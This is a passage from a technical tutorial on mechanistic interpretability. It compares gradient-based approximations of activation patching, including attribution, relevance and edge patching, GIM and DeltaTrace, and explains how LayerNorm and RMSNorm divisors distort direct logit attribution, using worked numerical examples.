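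GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching does the same job with the compute of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less. Patching single neurons one at a time is hardly feasible, because there are so many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

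Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on the John and Mary prompts in GPT-2 Small. The two agreed well for attention heads, including their queries, keys and values, but poorly for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream. Estimates based on a slope are most accurate for small changes, and replacing the entire stream at one position is a large change. Nanda suggests that the first MLP layer in this model acts as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so there is little reason to expect the layer's output to vary smoothly from one to another.

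An analyst can also take the gradient on the original input, as Kramár and colleagues do, to estimate the effect of patching the counterfactual activation into the original run. The two estimates can differ greatly. For example, suppose an attention score, which the softmax turns into an attention weight, is 6 on the original and 0 on the counterfactual. If the other scores stay fixed, the weight is a sigmoid function of this score, and here it falls by 0.498, from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, which gives an estimated fall of 0.015, more than 30 times too small. The slope at 0 is 0.25, which gives an estimated fall of 1.5, three times too large.

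Kramár and colleagues found that such flat regions caused many important queries and keys to receive low scores. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They found a second cause of missed components, which is that a component's direct effect can nearly cancel its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, which is ten times too small. To guard against this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. The precaution matters less when averaging over many pairs,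 because near-cancellations tend to be specific to one pair.

Missing a component is a worse error than a false alarm, because an analyst can patch the top-ranked components one by one and discard those with no real effect, but won't individually check those at the bottom of a list of billions. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest also patching random subsets of the low-ranked components. If these patches have little effect, the analyst can put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed.

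### From components to connections

Attribution patching can also score the connections between components. A later component reads the residual stream, which is a sum, so one can ask what would happen if it read a different value for just one term of that sum. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the formula of *edge attribution patching*, which dates from 2023. The score of the connection, or edge, from component $i$ to a later component $j$ is

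$$I_{ij} = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} ,$$

where $h_j$ is the input to component $j$ and the gradient comes from the original run. The only difference from the score of a whole component is where the gradient is taken. It measures the output's dependence on what $j$ reads, so the score leaves out any effect of $i$ that reaches the output without passing through $j$ directly.

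The score of component $i$ is the sum of $I_{ij}$ over every later reader of the stream, including the final projection to logits, because the gradients along the separate connections add up. The edge scores show which readers carry a component's estimated effect, and these may differ between two heads with the same total score. Estimating the edge scores requires no more forward or backward passes than estimating component scores. Real patching needs one pass per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

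### When two factors of a product change

A slope measures the effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed, so attribution patching has no term for interactions. If both variables in the earlier example $y = x_1 x_2$ change, from $(1,1)$ on the counterfactual to $(3,2)$ on the original, the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. Each slope is again the value of the other variable, which gives the following scores.

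| Where the slope comes from | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, $(3,2)$ | $2 \times 2 = 4$ | $1 \times 3 = 3$ | 7 |
| Counterfactual input, $(1,1)$ | $2 \times 1 = 2$ | $1 \times 1 = 1$ | 3 |
| Average along the straight line | $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ | $1 \times 2 = 2$ | 5 |

Neither gradient on its own gives scores that add up to 5. The reason becomes clear from expanding the change, with $\Delta$ for original minus counterfactual:

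$$\Delta y = x'_2\,\Delta x_1 + x'_1\,\Delta x_2 + \Delta x_1\,\Delta x_2 = 2 + 1 + 2 .$$

The last term is the interaction, the part of the change that occurs only when both variables change. The gradient at the counterfactual omits it, the gradient at the original includes it twice, and the average gradient along the line between them includes it once, split equally between the variables.

Activation patching would not have fixed this. Setting only $x_1$ to 3 in the counterfactual run raises the output by 2, and setting only $x_2$ to 2 raises it by 1. These increases equal the scores from the gradient at the counterfactual, because the product is linear in each variable separately. Attribution patching therefore matches activation patching exactly here, but the effects of patching each variable alone don't add up to the effect of patching both.

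The interaction can be the entire effect. If the output is the product of two variables and both rise from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, but both slopes at the counterfactual are zero, so neither variable gets credit. This is partly why Nanda recommends choosing prompts that differ in one key feature. A good pair keeps the other factor of each important product fixed, which makes the interaction term small.

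### Integrated gradients between the two runs

The last row of the table is integrated gradients with the counterfactual as the baseline. $m_i$ is the average slope along the straight line between the two runs, and the scores add up to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method can score either the input vectors or all the activations at an intermediate layer. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* uses it to compare a run with the prompt present with one where the prompt is masked, approximating the integral with 12 points on the line at each layer and generation step.

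The method was used to test whether a model relied on different layers to answer "Yes" and "No" after being fine-tuned to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The average depth of the scores was just above layer 7 of 24 for both answers, which made the hypothesis unlikely without any patching experiments. This test compared having a prompt with having none, so everything in the prompt counted as changed. Using a matched pair of prompts would restrict the attribution to the words that differ between them.

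The scores add up to the change only within one complete layer. Adding the scores from two layers would count the same change twice, because the activations in the later layer already contain the effects of the earlier one. Nanda likewise notes that attribution patching scores add up across heads in the same layer but not across layers.

The points along the line can also be unrealistic. No word lies halfway between the vectors for "hot" and "cold", so the integral averages over inputs that the model never receives. The total is still exact, but its division among the features depends partly on how the model behaves on those inputs. Using 12 points also takes 12 forward and backward passes, compared with a single backward pass for attribution patching.

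### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the low cost of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their method, *relevance patching*, computes

$$C_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \rho_c ,$$

where $\rho_c$ is the factor by which LRP multiplies the activation of component $c$ to get its relevance. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one above, because they estimate the effect of patching the counterfactual activation into the original run.

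In practice, the coefficient is a gradient computed with some parts of the network held constant, such as the normalisation scales. The activation functions in most transformers have the form $x\,g(x)$, where $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method treats $g(x)$ as a constant. The slope is then the function's output divided by its input. This is the slope of a line from the origin to the current point, which is steadier than the slope of the curve at that point. Some newer models also multiply two signals inside each MLP, and there the method halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. The method needed no special rule for attention.

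Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts like the John and Mary example. They correlated each method's scores with the results of real activation patching, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement up to scale. The table shows the correlations for four of the eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second in each cell.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
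|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The improvement is largest for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching was no better than noise. For attention outputs the gains are mostly small, and relevance patching did slightly worse on GPT-2 Small. Relevance patching was also clearly better on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model, but its correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 still leaves many components ranked wrongly. Correlation also ignores scale, so a high value is better evidence for the ranking of components than for the size of any one score.

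They also used relevance patching to find the internal features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, such as the choice between "likes" and "like". Groups of features chosen this way reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as groups chosen by integrated gradients with 10 steps. However, relevance patching requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture, while an ordinary gradient works on any network without modification.

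### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Real patching of one component at a time can also mislead, so it is not always the right target for an approximation to match. Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, where the first two carry the same information. Removing the first position's score moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second position's score has the same effect, so each position appears unimportant, although removing both changes the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

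The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let $s_k$ be the attention weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the score of position $j$ is

$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

If two positions share almost all the weight and have the same $g$, their difference is zero, and the remaining terms have tiny weights.

*Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM) makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The first flattens the attention weights by dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and slopes of 1, 1 and 0, the first position's gradient is proportional to $0.49 \times 0.02 \approx 0.010$. Flattening changes the weights to about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092 and raises the product to 0.042, so the gradient is no longer as close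 to zero. In tests, the modified gradient came closer to the effect of removing both scores. The second change holds normalisation scales fixed.

The third change halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two signals inside a gated MLP. Edin and colleagues explain it with a query $Q = 4X$ and a key $K = 5X$, which both depend on the input $X$. At $X = 3$, the product is $12 \times 15 = 180$, so setting $X$ to zero would lower it by 180. But the gradient is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, and multiplying this by 3 gives an estimate of 360, which halving corrects to 180.

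That correction is exact only because the counterfactual in the example is zero. If $X$ were 2 on the counterfactual, the product would be 80 and the true change 100. The ordinary gradient gives 120, and the halved one gives 60, which is further off. Halving would also turn the scores of 4 and 3 in the earlier product example into 2 and 1.5, with a sum of 3.5 instead of 5. So for small changes, halving makes the size of an estimate less accurate. It also changes the ranking between routes through the network, because some routes pass through more multiplications than others and are halved more times. Edin and colleagues themselves call the correction an oversimplification, because a component may affect the query much more than the key.

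They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers the John and Mary task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. A method ranks the edges in the network. The benchmark then keeps the top-ranked edges, patches the others with counterfactual values, and calculates the share of the model's logit difference that remains. Two measures summarise the curve of this share as the fraction of edges kept rises from 0 to 1. CPR is the area under the curve. It can exceed 1, because removing edges that hurt the right answer can make the rest outperform the full model. CMD is the curve's average distance from 1, the full model's value.

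| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients over the inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM is well ahead on the first measure and level with integrated gradients on the second. The second measure ranks edges by the size of their scores and ignores the sign, so GIM's advantage seems to lie in separating edges that help the answer from those that hurt it. Edin and colleagues object that the second measure lowers a method's score for correctly finding harmful edges. But that measure is more relevant than the first to an analyst who wants to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes.

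On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, actually patching each edge scored 2.30 on the first measure and GIM scored 2.24. In Qwen-2.5, GIM scored higher, with 2.02 against 1.21 on the same task and 2.47 against 0.85 on multiple-choice questions. An approximation can score higher than actual patching because the benchmark removes many edges together, whereas actual patching measured each edge alone. Agreeing with single patches, which is how relevance patching was tested, is therefore a different goal from scoring well on this benchmark.

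Edin and colleagues tested the three changes by removing one at a time, but only for scores on input tokens. When they masked the highest-scoring tokens in yes/no questions for Gemma-2-2B, the output fell by an average of 59% with the full method. It fell by 53% without the temperature change, 37% without the fixed normalisation scales, and only 9% without the halving. The temperature change is the paper's main novelty, but it contributed the least here, and removing it made no difference or helped in several other combinations of model and dataset. These tests used the vector for a blank space as the reference, which is closer than a matched pair to the "set it to zero" case that halving suits.

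### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, does away with local slopes altogether. A *secant* is the straight line through two points on a curve. If an operation inside the network turns an activation $a$ into $h$, DeltaTrace runs the model on both inputs and uses the slope of the secant between them:

$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h(x) - h(x')}{a(x) - a(x')} .$$

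Multiplying this slope by $\Delta a$ returns $\Delta h$ exactly, however curved the function is. In the attention example, where a score of 6 fell to 0, the secant slope is $0.498/6 \approx 0.083$. When the activation is the same in both runs, the method uses the ordinary derivative.

The slopes then pass backwards through the network in place of derivatives. Linear layers keep their weights. Where the network multiplies two changing quantities, the method uses the means of the two runs, which divides the interaction equally. For an attention head's output $Y = PV$, with weights $P$ and values $V$, this gives

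$$\Delta Y = \underbrace{\big(P' + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta P\big)}_{\text{mean weights}} \Delta V + \Delta P\, \underbrace{\big(V' + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta V\big)}_{\text{mean values}} .$$

In the query and key example with $X$ falling from 3 to 2, the mean query is 10 and the mean key is 12.5, so the calculated change is $4 \times 12.5 + 10 \times 5 = 100$, which matches the actual change. The softmax and the normalisation layers have their own exact rules.

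These rules ensure that the token scores add up to the change in output, because at every operation the credit passed to the inputs equals the credit received from the output. Unlike integrated gradients, the method has no integral to approximate. It requires two forward passes and one backward pass, plus some recomputation to save memory.

Exact conservation does not determine the shares, because giving the whole interaction to one factor would also preserve the total. Even with equal splitting, the shares can depend on the order of the network's operations. Let $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with each variable rising from 0 to 1. If the network computes $x_1 x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, equal splitting gives half the change to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If it computes $x_2 x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half instead. Integrated gradients gives each variable a third in both cases,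 because it depends only on the function, not on the order of the steps. The shares add up to 1 in every case. When several interacting factors change, a share such as "40% of the effect" therefore depends partly on the rule used to divide the effect.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on a fixed response, with selected prompt tokens either present or replaced by an end-of-text token. The method's rules would apply equally to a matched pair with aligned tokens, but the researchers did not test one. On 13 tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, they masked tokens in order of score and measured how quickly the probability of the response fell. A lower number means a faster fall, and so a better ranking. Of the seven methods tested, DeltaTrace had the lowest number on 10 of the 13 tasks. The table compares it with FlashTrace, a recent method for long responses, on some of these tasks.

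| Task | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys in a long text | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Find the values of 4 keys | 0.145 | 0.113 |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 0.429 | 0.352 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.116 | 0.183 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.232 | 0.349 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.070 | 0.128 |

DeltaTrace lost on all three tasks that ask for several keys, and the gap widened with the number of keys. The pattern was the same in Qwen3.5-9B, where it also lost narrowly on the longest task of following variable assignments. Yet on the multi-key tasks, its top-ranked tokens included more of the sentences that contained the answers. In Qwen3-8B with eight keys, they covered 13.6% of this evidence, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace. This mismatch may arise because DeltaTrace divides up the effect of masking everything together, which need not predict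 the effect of masking only some of the tokens. The test may also favour DeltaTrace in general, because the test masks tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference.

DeltaTrace recovered the most evidence on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, it found every supporting fact for Qwen3-8B in 85.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for AttnLRP, the version of LRP that Tan and colleagues used.

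### Choosing a method

For direct logit attribution, the two approaches give the same scores because the slope is the same in both runs, apart from any difference in normalisation scale. In other cases, the methods differ in how much compute they need and in what their scores add up to.

| Method | Passes per pair | Do the input scores add up to the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting gradient times input | 2 forward, 2 backward | Not in general |
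| Subtracting integrated gradients, $m$ steps | About $2m$ forward and $2m$ backward | Yes, if the baseline is the same |
| Attribution patching, relevance patching, GIM | 2 forward, 1 backward | Not in general |
| Integrated gradients between the runs, $m$ steps | About $m$ forward and $m$ backward | Yes, up to the error of the integral |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes |

Subtraction is better for finding how the model's use of *unchanged* words shifted, as with "reliable" in the earlier negation example. A direct method always gives "reliable" an input score of zero because the word is the same in both runs, though it can still detect the shift deeper in the network, where the activations at that word's position differ. Direct methods are better for finding which edited words or internal components account for the change in output, because they don't assign credit to inputs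 that stayed the same.

When there are thousands of heads or neurons to search, attribution patching or relevance patching can produce an initial ranking with little compute, and the analyst can then patch the top candidates directly. Relevance patching is preferable for MLP outputs if suitable rules exist for the architecture. Kramár and colleagues advise against relying on gradients for whole layers, because the change is large and there are few enough layers to patch one by one. GIM is well suited to finding a set of connections that work together, particularly if the analyst wants to know which ones help or hurt the answer.

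When the scores must add up to the whole change, one can use integrated gradients between the runs or DeltaTrace. Integrated gradients needs no special rules, while DeltaTrace takes less compute but needs a rule for every operation in the network. Running attribution patching twice, with the gradient from each run, is a simple way to check whether the change is small enough to skip these exact methods. If the two sets of scores roughly agree, an exact method may not be worth the extra compute. If they differ as much as 7 and 3 did in the product example, interactions or curvature matter, and it is safer to report how the shares vary with the method than to rely on one method.

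## Normalisation layers inside the network

Subtracting two sets of direct logit scores is straightforward only if the final normalisation layer divides by the same number in both runs. The divisors usually differ at least slightly because the layer computes a new one from each input. This division is part of the model's computation, unlike any rescaling that an analyst applies to finished scores.

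### The formulas

LayerNorm takes a vector $x$ of $H$ numbers and returns

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} x_h, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}(x_h-\mu)^2 + \epsilon} .$$

The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and usually has no bias:

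$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma}\odot\gamma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}x_h^2+\epsilon} .$$

We can merge the mean subtraction, gain and bias into the weights of neighbouring layers, but not the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on the input. After merging, component $c$ contributes $s_c/\sigma(z)$ to the logit difference, where $s_c = \langle v_c, d\rangle$ is its raw projection onto the answer direction and $z$ is the final residual stream.

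Every component helps to determine the divisor. Since $z$ is the sum of the vectors $v_c$, counting the token's initial vector as one of them, and $\epsilon$ is negligible,

$$\sigma(z)^2 = \frac{1}{H}\langle z, z\rangle = \frac{1}{H}\sum_c \langle v_c, z\rangle .$$

If one component writes a longer vector, $\sigma$ generally changes, and all the other components' scores change with it.

### A head that only appears to change

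Suppose a head projects 2.0 onto the answer direction in both runs, but the normalisation divisor is 10 on the original input and 8 on the counterfactual. The head's scores are then 0.20 and 0.25, so its output appears to have changed although only the divisor differs.

A component with no score of its own may change the divisor. Suppose component B writes a vector with a root mean square of 6 on the original input and nothing on the counterfactual. This vector is perpendicular to both the answer direction and the rest of the stream, which has a root mean square of 8 in both runs. Squares of perpendicular vectors add, so the divisor is $\sqrt{8^2+6^2} = 10$ on the original input and 8 on the counterfactual.

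| Component | Raw projection (both runs) | Original score | Counterfactual score | Difference, own divisors | Difference, shared divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Component B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8.0** | **0.80** | **1.00** | **−0.20** | **0** |

When each run uses its own divisor, the differences add up to the true change in the logit difference, but they attribute it to components that did not change. A shared divisor removes this artefact but also loses the change in output. B caused the output to fall by 0.20, yet neither calculation attributes any of that fall to B.

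The artefact is proportional to a component's score. If the divisors differ by 2%, a head with a score of 3.0 will shift by about 0.06 even if its output doesn't change, which could rank it above a low-scoring head with a real change of 0.05. A ranking by attribution difference can therefore list the components with the largest scores instead of those that respond to the factor.

### When the divisor carries the effect

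Some real components work much like B. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so their direct score on a logit difference is close to zero. They can still affect the model's confidence by changing LayerNorm's divisor, because a larger divisor pulls all the logits closer together.

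Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons, one at a time, with their averages. Each replacement made the model's predictions worse. The same replacements had no effect in a version of GPT-2 Medium with its LayerNorm divisions removed, which is strong evidence that the neurons work through the divisor. That version was also overconfident, although Baroni and colleagues think the loss of these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

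A factor can change a model's confidence through the divisor in the final normalisation layer. For example, changing "It is certainly" to "It is possibly" might make the model less confident without changing which answer it prefers. If the change in confidence came from the final divisor, an analysis that used the same divisor for both inputs would miss it. In a model that uses RMSNorm without a bias, the final divisor alone can't reverse a preference between two answers, because dividing the logit difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

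### Cached divisors and the true direct effect

The same issue affects scores on a single input. Direct logit attribution usually keeps, or *caches*, the divisor from the unmodified run:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{s_c}{\sigma(z)} .$$

The true direct effect comes from removing the component's vector from the final stream and letting the last normalisation layer recompute its divisor. With $S = \sum_c s_c$ for the total projection,

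$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{S}{\sigma(z)} - \frac{S - s_c}{\sigma(z - v_c)} .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the error of the cached version:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) - \mathrm{DLA}(c) = (S - s_c)\left[\frac{1}{\sigma(z)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(z-v_c)}\right] .$$

The bracket is the change in scale that the component causes, and the factor in front is the total contribution of the other components. A head with a small score can therefore have a large relative error, because even a slight change in scale is multiplied by that total. For component B on the original input, the cached score is 0, while the true direct effect is $8/10 - 8/8 = -0.20$.

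Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average size of the error by the average size of the direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
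| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The last row follows from the algebra, since the bracket is zero when the divisor is constant. The first row is more worrying, because direct logit attribution with a cached divisor is a standard tool. But the figure is an average over heads and text, so it doesn't mean every score is off by half. It also applies to the logit of one token. A logit difference leaves out whatever raises both answers' logits equally, which often makes $S$ smaller and should reduce the error. An attribution difference also cancels any error that is equal on the two inputs.

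### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

To remove LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues replaced each divisor $\sigma$ with a fixed number, its average at that point in the network. Replacing them all at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. They also added a training penalty that kept the size of the final residual stream similar across token positions. For all four sizes of GPT-2, the loss on a filtered set of web text was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than with the best LayerNorm version. On the unfiltered set, a few sequences made the largest model's average loss enormous.

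An analyst could avoid the divisor problem by using these models, but they differ internally from the originals. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than other tokens' vectors, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token also falls, from 55.3% to 45.3%. A component found in one of these models may therefore play a different role in the original, so the analyst should check the result there.

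Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Nanda had identified normalisation as a likely source of its errors, particularly when patching the whole residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested that case with 480 prompts like the John and Mary example, comparing the estimates with real patching at each layer. The average improvement over a fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Most of the error probably comes from other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs.

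### Freezing the divisor during backpropagation

Gradient methods have their own version of the cached divisor. The analyst runs the model normally, then treats $\sigma$ as a constant during the backward pass. This is called *freezing* the normalisation layer. For RMSNorm without its gain, a small change $\delta$ in the stream changes the layer's output by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\delta - \hat{z}\,\langle \hat{z}, \delta\rangle\Big), \qquad \hat{z} = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} .$$

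The second term removes the part of the change parallel to the stream, since lengthening a vector does not change its normalised form. Freezing $\sigma$ drops this term and leaves $\delta/\sigma$.

Kramár and colleagues analysed how freezing affects attribution patching in a toy network that only divides a vector by its length. Two cases show why freezing can help or hurt. In both, the original vector is $(1, 0)$, and each method estimates the output after that vector is replaced.

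| Replacement | True output | Ordinary gradient | Frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$: same length, new direction | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(1.1, 0)$: same direction, 10% longer | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1.1, 0)$ |

Freezing is exact when the two vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues found that it also helps when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees (a cosine similarity below ½), except in unusual cases where the replacement's component along the original vector is longer than the original vector itself. When the vectors are close together, freezing mostly makes the estimate worse.

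A single head or neuron supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so patching it usually changes the stream very little. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect freezing LayerNorm to be unhelpful for such components but probably useful for patching the whole stream. They did not test this on a real network. Even removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 did not help with patching the whole stream, which suggests that any benefit from freezing it may be small. This is only indirect evidence, because removing LayerNorm produces a different model, while freezing it leaves the forward pass unchanged.

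Edin and colleagues freeze the divisor in GIM, alongside its changes to attention and to products, because they want to estimate something other than the effect of removing one component alone. Suppose the whole stream points in one direction with a length of 10, and a head supplies 4 of it. Removing the head leaves a vector of length 6 in the same direction, which the layer scales back up, a form of self-repair that leaves the output unchanged. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts that removing the head alone would change nothing, whereas the frozen gradient attributes 40% of the output to the head.

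Leaving the divisor unfrozen is normally better for predicting the result of patching one small component. Freezing it is better for finding how much a component supplied before the layer compensated, which matters when several components may change together.

Edin and colleagues tested attribution scores by masking input tokens, where a larger fall in the output indicates better scores. Freezing the divisor mostly did better. In Llama-3.2 1B, unfreezing it made the fall smaller on all six datasets, for example from 0.69 to 0.36 on yes/no questions and from 0.68 to 0.61 on hate speech. In Qwen-2.5 3B, however, unfreezing made the fall larger on five datasets and left it unchanged on the sixth. In a second test on Qwen, which kept only the highest-scoring tokens, freezing did better on five of the six datasets. The best choice can therefore depend on both the model and the test.

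### Reading two runs at one scale

In their study of negation, Yoon and colleagues project each component's output onto the vocabulary for the original question, for the negated question and for the difference between them. All three readings use the final divisor from the run on the original question, so the difference between the first two readings equals the third.

Using the counterfactual's divisor instead would multiply every component's difference by the same number within a single pair, so the ranking of components would stay the same. The switch could change a ranking averaged over many pairs, because it changes how much weight each pair gets.

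Yoon and colleagues' main model, Gemma 3, has further normalisation layers that rescale the total output of each attention or MLP layer before the model adds it to the stream. For these, they take the divisor from each run separately. This is reasonable, because the resulting vectors are the ones the model actually added. But a head's contribution can then change because another head in the same layer wrote a longer vector, even with a shared final divisor.

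Earlier layers cause a similar problem in most transformers, because each attention and MLP layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. If an unrelated component makes the stream at some word 25% longer, a head that copies information linearly from that word will write a vector 20% shorter, other things being equal. A shared final divisor can't correct for this, because the head's output has changed.

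### Leaving the divisor out

Some methods omit the final normalisation divisor. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) look for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the relevant passage doesn't state it in the same words. They project what a head takes from each position onto the correct answer's output vector. They then take the total contribution of positions inside the passage and subtract the average contribution of positions outside it, scaled to the passage's length.

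Both sides of this contrast come from the same step of the same run, so they would have the same divisor. Including it would scale every head's score at that step by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged. But Gema and colleagues also average over all steps where the model produced a correct answer token, and the divisor varies between steps. Leaving it out gives more weight to steps where the residual stream has a larger norm.

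This can change the order of the heads. Suppose the divisor is 20 at one step and 5 at another.

| Head | Raw scores at the two steps | Raw average | Scores after division | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 and 2 | 2.0 | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.25 |

Head A ranks first without the divisor and second with it. Scores computed without the divisor still produced a useful ranking in practice. When Gema and colleagues disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, by making each head's attention independent of the current text, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling random heads had little effect. Leaving out the divisor is more likely to distort a contrast between two inputs than their scores, because the contrast subtracts quantities from runs with different divisors.

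### A procedure for matched pairs

The earlier split of a score difference into an activation term and a sensitivity term also works here, with the reciprocal of the divisor as the sensitivity. Define the shared divisor $\bar{\sigma}$ by averaging the reciprocals, $1/\bar{\sigma} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1/\sigma + 1/\sigma')$, where $\sigma$ is the original run's divisor and $\sigma'$ the counterfactual's. Then

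$$\frac{s_c(x)}{\sigma} - \frac{s_c(x')}{\sigma'} = \frac{s_c(x) - s_c(x')}{\bar{\sigma}} + \frac{s_c(x)+s_c(x')}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\right) .$$

The first term is the difference at a shared scale. Summing the second term over all components gives the total effect of the change in scale, which can be reported separately. In the example, this effect is $8 \times (0.100 - 0.125) = -0.20$, the entire change in output.

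1. Record both divisors for every pair, at the token position where the analysis reads the output. Do the same for a control edit, to see whether the factor changes the scale more than rewording does.
2. Compute each component's difference with each run's own divisor.
3. Compute it again with the shared divisor, and report the total effect of the change in scale separately.
4. Compare the two lists of differences, including the order in which they rank the components.

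The table shows how to interpret the possible results for a head when the divisors are 10 and 8.

| Raw projections | Difference, own divisors | Difference, shared divisor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.0 | −0.05 | 0 | The head did not change, but the scale did |
| 2.5 and 2.0 | 0 | 0.056 | The head changed, and the scale hid it |
| 3.0 and 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | The head changed, and the scale offset about half of it |

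If the two lists disagree, the analyst should treat the disagreement as a finding and look for its source. The formula for $\sigma^2$ can help locate it by assigning each component a share, $\langle v_c, z\rangle/H$. Subtracting each component's share in one run from its share in the other shows which components changed the divisor. In the example, component B's share is 36 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, which accounts for the whole difference in $\sigma^2$ between 100 and 64. B has a direct logit score of zero in both runs, so a ranking by attribution difference would have put it last.

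## Rescaling scores to compare components

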